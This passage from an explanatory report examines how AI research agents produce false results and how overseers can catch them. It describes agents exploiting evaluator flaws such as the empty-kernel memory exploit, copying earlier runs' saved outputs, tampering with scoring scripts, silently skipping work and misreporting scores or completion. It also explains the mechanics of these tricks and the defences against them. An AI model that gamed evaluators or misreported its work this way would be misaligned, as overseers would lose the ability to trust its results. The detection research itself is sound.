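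The reviewers recorded an integrity violation in 47 of the 282 reviews, affecting 39 of the 140 papers, or 27.9%. FabScore's figure for FARS is 10.0%, or 3 of 30 papers, a sample so small that the true share could plausibly be between 2% and 27%. Much of the gap may also exist because FabScore doesn't check citations, claims of novelty or experimental design. Among the reviews with a recorded violation, 16 described fabricated results and 20 described methods or baselines that didn't exist or didn't match the code. Together, these make up at most about 13% of all reviews.

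The human audit also has weaknesses. A paper counted if one reviewer flagged it, but 45 papers had only one reviewer, so additional reviewers might have flagged more papers. The reviewers chose which papers to review, and two of the named reviewers also developed FARS.

FARS's design helps explain why the numbers in its papers match its files so well. One agent runs the experiments and saves the results in a fixed place. Another decides what the paper can claim and links each central claim to the experiment that supports it. Before the paper is final, the system checks its numbers against the saved files. FabScore checks nearly the same thing, so the developers should expect a high score.

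These safeguards do less to improve the quality of the experiments. Tang and colleagues report that 64 reviews (22.7%) described problems with experimental design, such as unfair comparisons or omitted unfavourable runs. Reviewers recorded a violation in only 22 of those 64. The average rating was 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. FabScore can verify every number in an unfair comparison, because the code did produce those numbers as the paper describes.

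### Why the rates differ

An earlier benchmark, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), reported a much higher figure. Coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases, often making up results after their code failed to run. The sample for the experiment stage was small, with Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ten tasks.

FabScore found fabrications in half of the 30 papers by MLR-Agent, the system from that benchmark. The drop from 80% to 50% doesn't mean that the system improved, because the earlier figure includes invalid results as well as fabricated ones, while FabScore sets aside claims it can't settle. The 30 papers also came from three different language models.

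Agents that start with working code seem to fabricate less. The AI Scientist used older models than MLR-Agent but fabricated a much smaller share of its claims, and FabScore detected no data fabrication in its papers. Its developers supplied the datasets and a working program to edit, so it had fewer chances to get stuck and invent a substitute. MLR-Agent had no starting code. AutoSOTA, the system that Shen and colleagues audited, also starts from existing code, taken from published papers, and its repositories rarely contained hardcoded results. But these systems differ in many other ways, including the difficulty of their research questions. Testing the explanation would require giving the same agent the same tasks with and without starting code.

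Chen and colleagues suggest that better models may also account for part of FARS's low rate. They credit its division of labour among several agents as well, and their data can't separate the two effects.

The definition of failure matters at least as much. On *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed, 84% of submissions failed the integrity check, slightly above the figure from *MLR-Bench* a year earlier, despite much newer models. But a submission fails if it misses a single integrity criterion, and most failures came from papers that didn't match the work behind them, not from hardcoded values. Although the two rates are similar, the typical fault seems to have shifted from invented results towards real numbers with the wrong description.

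The newest agents differed widely on that benchmark. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the official judge, and it might favour its own work. But the more lenient second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked the agents, grouped by company, in the same order on the sample it graded.

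A low rate of fabrication in finished papers can also understate how often agents fabricate results during the research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research projects in which a lead agent assigned tasks to subagents. The researchers read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved, and found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The lead agent, which had been explicitly told to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five before the final draft.

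## Speed-ups and scores produced by a faulty evaluator

In most of the cases so far, the false number came from the agent's experiment code. It can also come from the evaluator, the program that scores the agent's work. The agent may then copy the score into its report accurately, and anyone who re-runs the evaluator will get the same score.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that uses language models to write faster GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU) and does one piece of a neural network's arithmetic, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The system took operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and tried to write kernels that gave the same output in less time. The speed-up is PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's, so a speed-up of 2 means the kernel takes half as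 long.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that its system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 operations in KernelBench, a public benchmark. The median speed-up among those 186 was 1.52. A few were far larger, and the highest in the report's charts is 128.51.

Outside users soon tested the published kernels. They posted online that one kernel with a claimed 150-fold speed-up, approximately, was slower than PyTorch. The 150 figure comes from their posts and doesn't appear in the report's charts. The current version of the report thanks a Twitter user, main_horse, for helping to identify the problem. It says the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". The company's public statement, quoted in the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver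 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), says "in a number of cases" instead. Neither passage identifies the affected kernels.

### How a kernel that does nothing can pass

A kernel evaluator normally runs PyTorch's version of the operation, then the new kernel on the same input, and compares the outputs. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes how a kernel can pass this check without computing anything.

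Suppose that PyTorch computes the right answer, the numbers 3, 7 and 2, and writes them to the chip's memory. The evaluator copies them for the comparison and releases the original space for reuse, but releasing memory doesn't usually erase it. The new kernel may then be given the same space for its output, with 3, 7 and 2 still there. If the kernel does nothing instead of overwriting them, the evaluator finds a perfect match. If PyTorch took 3 milliseconds and the empty kernel took 0.02 to start and stop, the evaluator would calculate a 150-fold speed-up. These numbers are invented, and Sakana AI's statement is too brief to show whether its exploit worked in exactly this way.

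Re-running the evaluator is likely to repeat the error, because the program will probably use memory in the same order each time. Averaging over many runs reduces random noise but doesn't correct a false measurement. Sakana AI averaged each kernel's time over 2,000 runs, according to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026). New inputs may not expose the empty kernel either, since the evaluator first computes the right answer for each one and leaves it in memory. Lange and colleagues had checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial code. If they ran those checks through the same evaluator, that could explain why they missed the exploit.

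A separate evaluator can easily expose the problem. It might run the new kernel before PyTorch's version, or first fill the output memory with an obviously wrong value such as −999. The empty kernel would then return garbage or −999s. Whoever writes the second evaluator doesn't need to know about the flaw in the first, because independently written code is unlikely to have the same one. Copying parts of the original evaluator would lose this advantage.

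Sakana AI's search method also made the flaw more harmful. The system generated 40 kernels for each operation and showed the language models up to five of the correct ones as examples for their next attempts. An empty kernel is faster than any real one, so if the evaluator accepts it, it becomes both the best result and an example to imitate. If 1% of kernels exploit the flaw, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of 40 does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. So even if only "a small percentage" of kernels exploit the flaw, the winning kernel could be one of them for a third of the operations.

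### When the task is at fault

Some of the large speed-ups may instead have come from operations whose output doesn't depend on their input. The operation with the speed-up of 128.51 applies a convolution (a standard step in image processing), then a group normalisation, then an average. Group normalisation rescales each group of numbers so that its average is zero. With PyTorch's default settings, the final average is therefore zero whatever the input, so a kernel could skip the convolution and return zero.

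Another operation, with a reported speed-up of about 84 times, applies a softmax after an average. A softmax turns a set of numbers into shares that add up to 1, so if the average leaves only one number, its share is always 1. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab mentions this pattern among the faults it has since fixed in KernelBench. These explanations are inferences from the names of the operations, not findings about the kernels themselves.

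A separate evaluator with clean memory would pass a kernel that returns such a constant, because the constant is the correct answer to the task as written. To catch this kernel, the overseer would have to change the task, for example by using different normalisation settings so that the answer is no longer zero. This is a perturbation test, which changes an input that should change the result.

A very large speed-up can also be real. The system reached a speed-up of about 57 times when multiplying a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along its main diagonal. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, a program that treats the diagonal matrix as a full one does 4,096 times as many multiplications as necessary. If PyTorch's version did this, a 57-fold speed-up is plausible, though it reflects the slow baseline more than the new kernel.

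*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper later that year, measured how much KernelBench's faults affected reported speed-ups. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already found problems in about 40 of the benchmark's tasks. On 200 KernelBench tasks, an updated version of Sakana AI's system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13×. When the researchers excluded the faulty tasks, the average fell to 1.49×. Some kernels had passed the benchmark's checks with fake speed-ups of 50× to 120×. A single fake speed-up of 120× can raise the average over 200 tasks by about 0.6, so the median is a safer summary.

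The same paper introduces a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several inputs and starting values and times it in more than one way. The best speed-up on this benchmark was about 2.5 times for the forward pass, the part of the computation that produces a network's output. The tasks differ from KernelBench's, so this figure isn't a direct correction of the earlier results.

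An overseer can also compare a kernel's time with the physical limits of the chip. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works through the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100, using 16-bit numbers. The multiplication takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second:

> 137 billion ÷ 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.14 milliseconds

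Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but the chip can do this during the calculation, so the limit is 0.14 milliseconds. Any kernel with a shorter time can't have done the full calculation. Checking times against this limit takes almost no effort and would catch the invented empty kernel, which took 0.02 milliseconds, if it were presented as doing this multiplication. The check would miss a kernel that avoids the full calculation but still takes longer than the limit.

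False results can remain in use long after someone has found the fault. Sakana AI published about 30,000 kernels, and *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* compares its own system with them. For each of 59 problems, the paper's researchers reviewed the code of the fastest kernel labelled "correct". If it gamed the benchmark or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. They used Sakana AI's reported speed-ups instead of running the kernels themselves, so their comparison still depends on the original timings.

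### Saved results from an earlier run

The evaluator can also work correctly but score results that the current run didn't produce. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes such a case. Its benchmark gives an agent the data, baselines and scoring code from a published paper but withholds the paper's own method, and the agent has to invent one that does better.

One task was to explain a model's predictions on time series, such as sensor readings. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5, couldn't generate the synthetic data it needed. It searched the computer, found folders from five earlier runs and copied about 6 megabytes of saved files into its own data folder. The files included importance scores, which are the main output of an explanation method. Garikaparthi and colleagues call this "unambiguous cheating". They discovered the problem while setting up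 the benchmark and fixed it before the final runs.

Cached outputs also get into ordinary research code without any cheating. Programmers often write something like this:

```python
if os.path.exists("results.json"):
    scores = json.load(open("results.json"))
else:
    scores = run_experiment()
    json.dump(scores, open("results.json", "w"))
```

The first line looks for a results file. If the file exists, the program loads it. Otherwise, it runs the experiment and saves the scores for next time. This saves hours when the experiment is slow and the programmer only wants to redraw a figure. But the program doesn't check which version of the code produced the file. If an agent fixes a serious bug in `run_experiment()` and forgets to delete the file, the program will keep returning the old scores. It will also load scores that came from another project or that someone typed in by hand.

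Whether a clean environment helps depends on where the file is:

| Location of the saved result | What happens in a clean environment |
|---|---|
| A shared folder or temporary cache on the agent's machine | The file is missing, so the program recomputes the result or crashes |
| The submitted folder | The program loads the file, and the number matches |
| An online store that the program downloads from | The program loads the file if it has internet access, and the number matches |

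If the ResearchGym agent had read the files from their original location, re-running its code in a clean environment would have exposed the problem. But the agent copied the files into its own workspace, so they would probably have been included in any submission.

To test for this, the overseer can sort the submitted files into inputs, such as the original dataset, and outputs that the code should be able to produce, then delete the outputs and re-run everything. If the program stops because a file is missing, the submission may not contain the code that made that file. The conference audit of submission 295 reached the same conclusion about two data files by reading the code.

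Recomputing everything can take a long time. ResearchGym's tasks allow up to 24 hours on a GPU, and much of that may go on training. A faster option is to keep the trained model but delete its predictions and scores before re-running the code. That tests the scoring stage, though the overseer still has to trust that the described training produced the model. An agent could also store finished results in a file that looks like input data. The running time may reveal this, since an experiment that supposedly took ten hours shouldn't finish in ten seconds.

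### Protecting the evaluator from the agent

In many machine-learning projects, the scoring program is in the same folder as the rest of the code, where an agent can edit it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how often agents tamper with it and which defences help.

Each trial in the benchmark starts with a fresh copy of a workspace containing a training script, an evaluation script, a reference version of the scoring code and the data. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of film reviews. An agent proposes edits to the files, and the benchmark applies them and runs the training and evaluation. It records every edit, logs which files the training script reads and compares the reported score with a reference score.

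Atinafu and Cohen distinguish evaluator tampering from train-test leakage. Evaluator tampering means changing how the program computes or reports the score, so that the reported score differs from the model's real score on the test data. Train-test leakage means that the training script reads the test data or its answers, which should stay hidden until the final evaluation. The model then really does score well on that data, but only because its training used the answers.

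The experiments tested two defences. One computes the score with a protected copy of the scoring code, kept outside the agent's workspace, and the other stops the training script from reading the test data. A scripted attacker, written to try both kinds of cheating, ran 120 times per language model under each combination of defences. Ordinary agents, which were told to improve the score but given no suggestion to cheat, ran 240 times.

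| Defence | Scripted tampering succeeds | Scripted leakage succeeds | Ordinary agents' trials with a false score or leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Protected scoring code only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Blocked test data only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An overseer who re-ran a workspace whose evaluation script had been edited to inflate the score would get the inflated score again. Scoring with a protected copy of the original script removes this inflation, but it doesn't help with leakage, because a model trained on the test answers gets a high score even when the scoring code is correct.

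The zeros for tampering follow from the benchmark's design. When the scoring code is protected, the benchmark replaces the agent's reported score with the one from the protected copy, so editing the evaluation script can't affect the result. The experiment therefore shows that the defence was set up correctly, but it doesn't show that agents stopped trying to tamper with the script.

The 50% needs more caution because it combines two kinds of ordinary agent, with equal numbers of trials. The overall rate was about half for both language models, but the published totals don't separate the two kinds of agent. One kind might have edited the evaluator every time and the other never. In that case, the figure would mostly reflect how the researchers set up the agents. The language models, TinyLlama and a Qwen1.5 chat model with 7 billion parameters, were also far weaker than the models behind current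 research agents. A stronger agent might tamper less often, or in ways that are harder to detect.

Ordinary agents made no recorded attempts at leakage, but some attempts may have gone unnoticed because the file log can miss reads by separate programs that the training script starts. To check for false alarms, Atinafu and Cohen also ran a control that made no edits. The detectors never flagged it as cheating. With no defences, the reported and reference scores still differed in 7 of 120 trials with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen, but the researchers classed these as inconclusive because a small mismatch can arise without tampering.

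The control took about 2% longer with both defences than with neither. For ordinary agents, protecting the scoring code added 25–31% to the typical running time, while blocking the test data alone added only a few per cent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations that agents trigger as they edit and retry. The percentage increase would probably be smaller for projects that spend most of their time on training, because the time needed to score a finished model doesn't depend much on how long it was trained.

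### What a trusted evaluator can settle

A trusted evaluator consists of scoring code and test data that the overseer holds and the agent cannot alter. The agent submits something the overseer can score, such as a trained model or a kernel. A cached score or an edited evaluation script then has no effect, and an agent whose script only draws success rates from a random number generator has nothing to submit. The overseer should also keep the test data secret, because an agent that can read the answers can cheat without altering them.

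An evaluator can be wrong even if the agent can't edit it. Sakana AI's statement describes a flaw that was already in the evaluation code and doesn't indicate that the system had edited that code. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new exploits appear after each fix, often harder to detect than the last, and recommends inspecting any high-scoring output by hand.

An overseer can test the evaluator before relying on it. Garikaparthi and colleagues put each paper's withheld method back into their benchmark and confirmed that the scores came out close to the published ones, which shows that the evaluator scores good work correctly. The overseer should also submit something worthless, such as an empty kernel, and check that it fails. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes another safeguard for kernel and algorithm optimisation, scoring the agent's code on tasks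 the agent hasn't seen.

An evaluator with no bugs can still measure the wrong thing. Dozens of KernelBench's original tasks took only microseconds on an H100, so starting a kernel could take longer than the computation itself. One of them, a simple operation called ReLU, took 0.013 milliseconds. Even an accurate timing would have revealed little about how well the kernel was written. The developers fixed this by making the task about 530 times longer.

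The agent can also give a false account of how it got a real score. Some models write a CUDA kernel but leave it unused and call an existing library. The output is correct and the time is real, but both come from the library.

In ResearchGym, Claude Code reported real scores from two versions of its model as if they came from a single method. The task was to match images with text. One version found the right text for an image 79.0% of the time but the right image for a text only 0.1% of the time. The other found the right image 79.26% of the time but the right text only 0.1% of the time. Claude Code reported only the two high scores, which average about 79%, while each real version averages about 40% over the two directions. Garikaparthi and colleagues noticed this when they checked the results, and threw them out.

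A trusted evaluator that required one model and tested it in both directions would have caught the mix-up. The causal-inference agent in Shen and colleagues' audit credited its lower error to the wrong technique. A trusted evaluator would not have caught that mistake, because scoring code can confirm an error rate without showing what produced it.

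## Experiments that finish without doing the work

A program can skip much of an experiment and still finish normally and output a number. This is silent skipping if the report doesn't mention the omission. The score comes from a real computation, rather than being typed in or loaded from an old file, but that computation is smaller than the one in the paper or different from it. A re-run usually repeats the same computation.

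### How failures disappear from a score

When a Python program meets a problem such as a missing file, it raises an exception, an error signal that normally stops the program. A programmer can write code that catches the exception and carries on. That makes sense when one corrupt record shouldn't end a ten-hour job, but it also makes failures easy to ignore. This invented script measures a classifier's accuracy:

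```python
correct = scored = 0
for item in test_items:
    try:
        correct += (model.predict(item.text) == item.label)
        scored += 1
    except Exception:
        continue
print(f"Accuracy: {correct / scored:.1%}")
```

If the model raises an error on an item, `except Exception` catches it and `continue` moves on to the next item. The failed item adds nothing to `correct` or `scored`, so the denominator excludes it.

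Suppose that the test set has 1,000 items and that 400 of them are too long for the model to process. The model classifies 540 of the other 600 correctly. The script then reports:

> 540 ÷ 600 = 90%

The share of all the items that the model got right is much lower:

> 540 ÷ 1,000 = 54%

The same 400 items are too long on every run, so every re-run prints 90.0%. The program also returns exit code 0, the standard signal that it finished without an error. An automated check that looks only at the exit code and the score will pass.

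If someone fixed the length problem, the new model's accuracy on the full test set could be anywhere from 54% (all 400 missing items wrong) to 94% (all 400 right). Long texts tend to be harder, so the missing items are probably not typical, and leaving them out can reverse a comparison. Suppose an older classifier handles every item and gets 700 right, including 560 of the 600 shorter ones. Its reported accuracy is 70%, so the new model, at 90%, appears to win by 20 points. But on the 600 items that both models can process, the older one is ahead, with 93% against 90%.

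A simple fix is for the script to include the failures in the score by dividing by `len(test_items)`, or to stop if any item fails. An agent could also keep the 90% if the report states that it covers only 600 of the 1,000 items.

Fallback code can hide larger omissions. A program might use a small sample when the full dataset fails to download. If it can't load a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights, the numbers a model learned in training), it might build the same model with random weights. It might also stop a loop over twelve configurations at a time limit and average the results it has.

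Whether a re-run repeats the skip depends on what caused it:

| Cause of the skip | Re-run on a similar machine | Re-run on a faster or better-connected machine |
|---|---|---|
| Some items are too long for the model | Same number | Same number |
| The chip runs out of memory on some items | Usually the same number | Fewer failures, so the number may change |
| A dataset or checkpoint fails to download | Similar number if the download fails again | The download works, so the number probably changes |
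| A loop reaches its time limit | Similar number | More configurations finish, so the number may change |

An overseer with better equipment than the agent may therefore get a mismatch, and could easily mistake it for ordinary variation between machines.

AI-written code may mishandle exceptions more often than human-written code. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, used a scanner with fixed rules to compare 955 files attributed to AI agents with 955 human-written files, matched by language and size. The scanner flagged 263 exception-handling problems in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. In one typical pattern, a function catches the error when saving a record fails and returns "ok" anyway. Parris suggests that training encourages this because human raters penalise a crash more heavily than a wrong result that looks fine, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation. The scanner can also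 flag harmless code, and the files came from public software projects, not from research agents' experiments.

### Thirty attempts to reproduce published methods

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, looked for skipped and altered work in 30 runs of ABE-Ralph, their system for reproducing machine-learning papers. In each run, a language-model agent tried to reproduce one well-known method, and the system checked the outcome against a written specification. They report a "robust execution rate" of 93% but class only 13 runs, or 43%, as clean. The other 17 had at least one of five problems, and 12 of them had more than one:

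| Problem | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 | An object detector has no results on a main benchmark |
| Silent change to the protocol | 6 | A model trains from scratch instead of from its checkpoint |
| Core method omitted or replaced | 5 | A lookup replaces a text generator |
| Small scale reverses the conclusion | 4 | An image model loses to older networks without large-scale pretraining |
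| Results under unexpected names | 2 | A results file contains "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

The lookup comes from a run on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method that finds relevant documents and has a language model, the generator, write an answer from them. According to the paper's main text, the generator failed to compile, so the agent replaced it with an exact-match text lookup and matched the expected metrics without any training. The case notes say instead that the generator answered from its own memory when retrieval failed, and that 1.8% of those answers were exactly right, against 42.1% when retrieval worked. The paper doesn't reconcile the two accounts, but under either one the score doesn't measure the full method, because the generator or the retrieval was missing.

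PEGASUS is a summarization model whose main advantage is supposed to come from a special kind of pretraining, an early round of training on large amounts of text. The agent in the PEGASUS run couldn't download the pretrained checkpoint, so it trained the model from scratch on 50,000 examples. The model scored 32% below BERT and 55% below BART, two rival models, which reversed the published ranking. Re-running that training would give similar scores, but it couldn't show whether PEGASUS's pretraining works, because the tested model never had any.

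DDIM generates images faster than an earlier method called DDPM. According to the main text, the agent tested one of three required configurations, while the case notes list four of twelve planned conditions, with a single random seed. Both fractions equal a third, so they may describe the same run in different units. The agent also never ran DDPM, so it did not test the claim about speed.

The clearest false claim comes from the run on PPO, a method that trains a program by trial and error. The agent planned nine experiments with simulated robots, which need continuous control (finely graded movements), and all nine experiments crashed. In its report, the agent still claimed success at continuous control, based on CartPole, a simple game in which the program balances a pole by pushing left or right. An overseer who re-ran the CartPole experiment could reproduce the score exactly and still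 have no evidence about the robots.

Other case notes support the labels less well. Five runs are labeled as omitting or replacing the core method, but two of them (including DDIM) got that label because the agent never ran the baselines. In a third, training was unstable, which can happen in a faithful experiment. That leaves RAG and a BERT run in which the agent chose its own language tasks instead of the specified ones.

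The two naming mismatches are not scientific faults. Both runs had other problems, so 17 runs would still have a fault without this category. The main text's example of a naming mismatch is a run on a search method called DPR, but the case notes list that run as clean.

In some of the 16 incomplete runs, the agent may have disclosed that work was missing. Yu and colleagues define the category as stopping early while claiming full validation, but most of the case notes list only the missing results, not whether the agent disclosed the gap in its report. With 30 runs, the true rate of incomplete execution could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%, even if the chosen methods were a fair sample of machine-learning research.

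A larger study also suggests that false claims of completed work are common. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed, reports such claims in 68 of 135 submissions. That figure comes from the benchmark's language model judge, so a more lenient judge might give a lower one. Lee, Kim and colleagues also inspected the records of 64 runs by hand and found that in 21 the agent had cut the scope of the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

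### A contract fixed before the run

The overseer needs a list of the required steps to recognise when one has been skipped. ABE-Ralph puts this list in a contract, a structured file created before the agent writes any code. The contract is supposed to name the method's essential components, the datasets and their minimum sizes, the baselines, and the measurements that would count as success or failure.

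Yu and colleagues print the contract for DPR, a method for finding passages that answer a question. The contract names two datasets and a baseline, BM25, which is an older method based on matching words. For recall at 20 (here, how often the first 20 passages include an answer), the expected value is 0.78 and the accepted range is 0.73 to 0.80. DPR must also beat BM25 on every main measure, and the agent is limited to 18 hours on a laptop graphics chip.

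Even this example gives no minimum dataset size and doesn't fill in the field for essential components. The language model GPT-4.1 generated it, so an overseer who relied on such contracts would first need to check them for omissions.

After the run, ABE-Ralph applies three checks. The numerical check has two conditions:

> The new method beats the baseline, or loses to it, as in the original paper.
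>
> |new result − published result| ÷ |published result| ≤ tolerance

If an agent measured 0.75 for DPR and 0.60 for BM25, the order would be right. The DPR score would be 0.03 below 0.78, a difference of about 4% (0.03 ÷ 0.78), which is within a tolerance of 5%.

For the semantic check, a language model judges whether the experiment supports the paper's claims. The structural check compares the program's structure with the reference method's, to catch an agent that has removed an essential part of a neural network.

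The procedures in the paper's appendix are weaker than these descriptions. The numerical check only looks for the names of the datasets and the method in the results file, and its outcome doesn't affect the final verdict. The semantic check gives the language model the claims and the agent's report, but not the code or logs, so an agent could skip a step, hide this in its report, and pass. The structural check searches the main program for the names of the essential components, so an agent could pass by defining a component it never uses. The DPR contract lists no components, so any program would pass its structural check.

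Yu and colleagues tested the contribution of each check by removing them one at a time. The full system scored 44.2 out of 100 in this test:

| Removed check | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Numerical | 0.7 |
| Semantic | 5.5 |
| Structural | 1.6 |

The researchers conclude that the semantic check matters most. This ranking is plausible, since a shortcut can produce a believable number, but the test doesn't measure how many shortcuts each check catches. The score is the researchers' own weighted average of design, reliability, rigour and completeness. To "remove" a check, they deleted related instructions from the agent's prompt. Without the structural check, for example, the agent also skipped its search for existing code to build on, which could lower the score by itself. The full system scored only 44.2 in this test, compared with 58.8 in the paper's main comparison, and the paper doesn't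 explain the difference.

That comparison offers some support for the system as a whole. Claude Code received equivalent instructions in its prompt, without ABE-Ralph's workflow and checks, and scored 51.0. But the paper doesn't report how often Claude Code skipped work, so the 7.8-point gap may have little to do with skipping. The 17 problem runs also took place under ABE-Ralph's own contracts, so the contracts didn't stop the agents from departing from them.

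Relying on a language model for the semantic check is another weakness. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems, including their own, test the claims of 16 papers without seeing the papers. Three human experts and two language models graded the results on criteria that included whether a system had silently substituted a smaller dataset. The experts found larger differences between the systems than the language models did, and Wang and colleagues suggest that people notice subtle errors in method more readily. In one case, Claude Code had steered a model's behaviour with a different technique from the one the experiment required.

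Parris also compared his scanner with a language model on single files. For two of the files, the model marked as passed every check that the scanner had marked as failed, seven in one file and eight in the other. Without a human verdict on those files, it is unclear whether the model missed real faults or the scanner raised false alarms.

Comparing the completed runs with a list of required runs is a better way to find missing ones than relying on judgment, provided that the list comes from the contract. Lee and colleagues describe an agent, Claude Fable 5, that planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of runs from the schedule. The checker reported "41/41", although the plan called for 45 runs. This is the same mistake as dividing by 600 instead of 1,000, and re-running the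 checker would give 41/41 again.

The contract also has to stay fixed once results start to arrive. In preregistration, scientists commit to their methods and analyses in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template that also records the exact models, settings and prompts. It includes the date of access because a provider may change a model without changing its name.

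Software can block an experiment from running if its committed files have changed. In *SlowLab* (2026), the experiment would not start unless the digital fingerprints of 167 locked files matched. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a command that won't run if the protocol file differs from the committed version by even one byte. Locking the files prevents later changes, but a locked script can still contain `except Exception: continue`, which skips a failed step in a loop and lets the run carry on.

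Who keeps the contract also matters. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) acknowledges that the timestamp on its plan comes from the project's own repository, which is weaker evidence than registration with an outside body. An overseer can avoid this problem by keeping a copy that the agent can't edit.

### When a smaller experiment is legitimate

Researchers often have to scale down an experiment, and the DPR contract allows smaller batches and fewer rounds of training. Lee and colleagues also accept that cutting the scope can be reasonable in research, although the agent then hasn't carried out the task it was given. The overseer has to decide whether the smaller experiment can still support the claim.

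If a chip runs out of memory during training, ABE-Ralph's rules let the agent process fewer images at a time and combine the resulting corrections before it updates the model. This usually gives nearly the same training. The rules forbid shrinking the images from 256 × 256 to 64 × 64 pixels, which would discard 94% of the pixels and could remove details the model needs.

Other reductions make the original claim untestable even if the report discloses them. In the run on the Vision Transformer, an image model that depends on large-scale pretraining, the agent trained the model from scratch on a small dataset, and older networks outperformed it. That result could support the conclusion that the model does poorly under those conditions, but not that the original paper was wrong.

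The reason an agent stops early matters too. If it stops after four of twelve configurations because time has run out, the sample may be incomplete but fair. If it stops because the first four look good, the average will be too high. A stopping rule written in advance keeps the agent from deciding when to stop based on its results. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, one of fifteen planned runs kept failing. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers committed to recording it as missing if it failed again. It did, and they left the gap in the results instead of estimating a value.

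*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* likewise discloses that some groups of trials were smaller than planned, so readers can allow for the greater uncertainty. A reader who sees only the classifier's 90% has no reason to do so.

AI agents can be candid about such shortfalls. In one of the runs that Lee and colleagues inspected, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed a data-efficiency target and done worse on all three materials used to test transfer. It then wrote the paper around those results. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent stopped trying to meet the objectives, but an overseer would have more reason to trust that paper than one that reports 41/41. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also found that its agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results.

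The disclosure should appear beside the number, since a reader may not read the limitations section. For the DDIM run, one sentence would have been enough: "Four of twelve conditions finished, with one seed, and we did not run DDPM." The claim about speed would still have been untested, but the overseer would have known that without reading the code.

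## Real computations that give a misleading number

An analysis can use real data, run every step and still give a misleading number. A well-known example is *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), in which Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared economic growth at different levels of public debt in 20 advanced economies. For 1946–2009, they reported average growth of about 3–4% a year when debt was below 90% of GDP (a country's yearly output), and −0.1% when it was above. American and European politicians cited the paper when arguing for cuts to public spending.

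Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, tried to reproduce the figures from the economists' public data and couldn't. His repeated failures made him curious, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), and in April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet. Its results came very close to the published ones, so an overseer who only re-ran the file would have accepted the −0.1% average. Herndon and two of his professors read the formulas instead. Their paper, *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013), put the correct average at 2.2%.

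### From −0.1% to 2.2%

The spreadsheet averaged in two stages. It took each country's average growth over its high-debt years, then averaged the countries. Seven countries entered the calculation (Greece, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the UK, the US and New Zealand, in that order):

> (2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 2.4 − 2.0 − 7.9) ÷ 7 ≈ −0.1

One problem was that the formula covered rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Only Belgium's absence affected this average, because Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% in the period, and the high-debt years for Australia and Canada were missing from the calculation anyway.

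The calculation also omitted 1946–50 for Australia and Canada and 1946–49 for New Zealand, all years of high debt. New Zealand's economy grew by 7.7%, 11.9% and 10.8% in three of its four omitted years and shrank by 9.9% in the other. Without them, its average came from 1951 alone, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. Someone also miscopied that figure into the summary as −7.9%.

The weighting made this worse. Each country counted equally, so New Zealand's one bad year had as much influence as 19 years of British growth. Herndon and colleagues gave every year the same weight instead. Their published combinations of errors show what happens when the corrections are applied in turn:

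| Correction | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| None (published figure) | −0.1% |
| Fix the copying error | 0.0% |
| Extend the formula to all the countries | 0.3% |
| Restore the omitted years | 1.9% |
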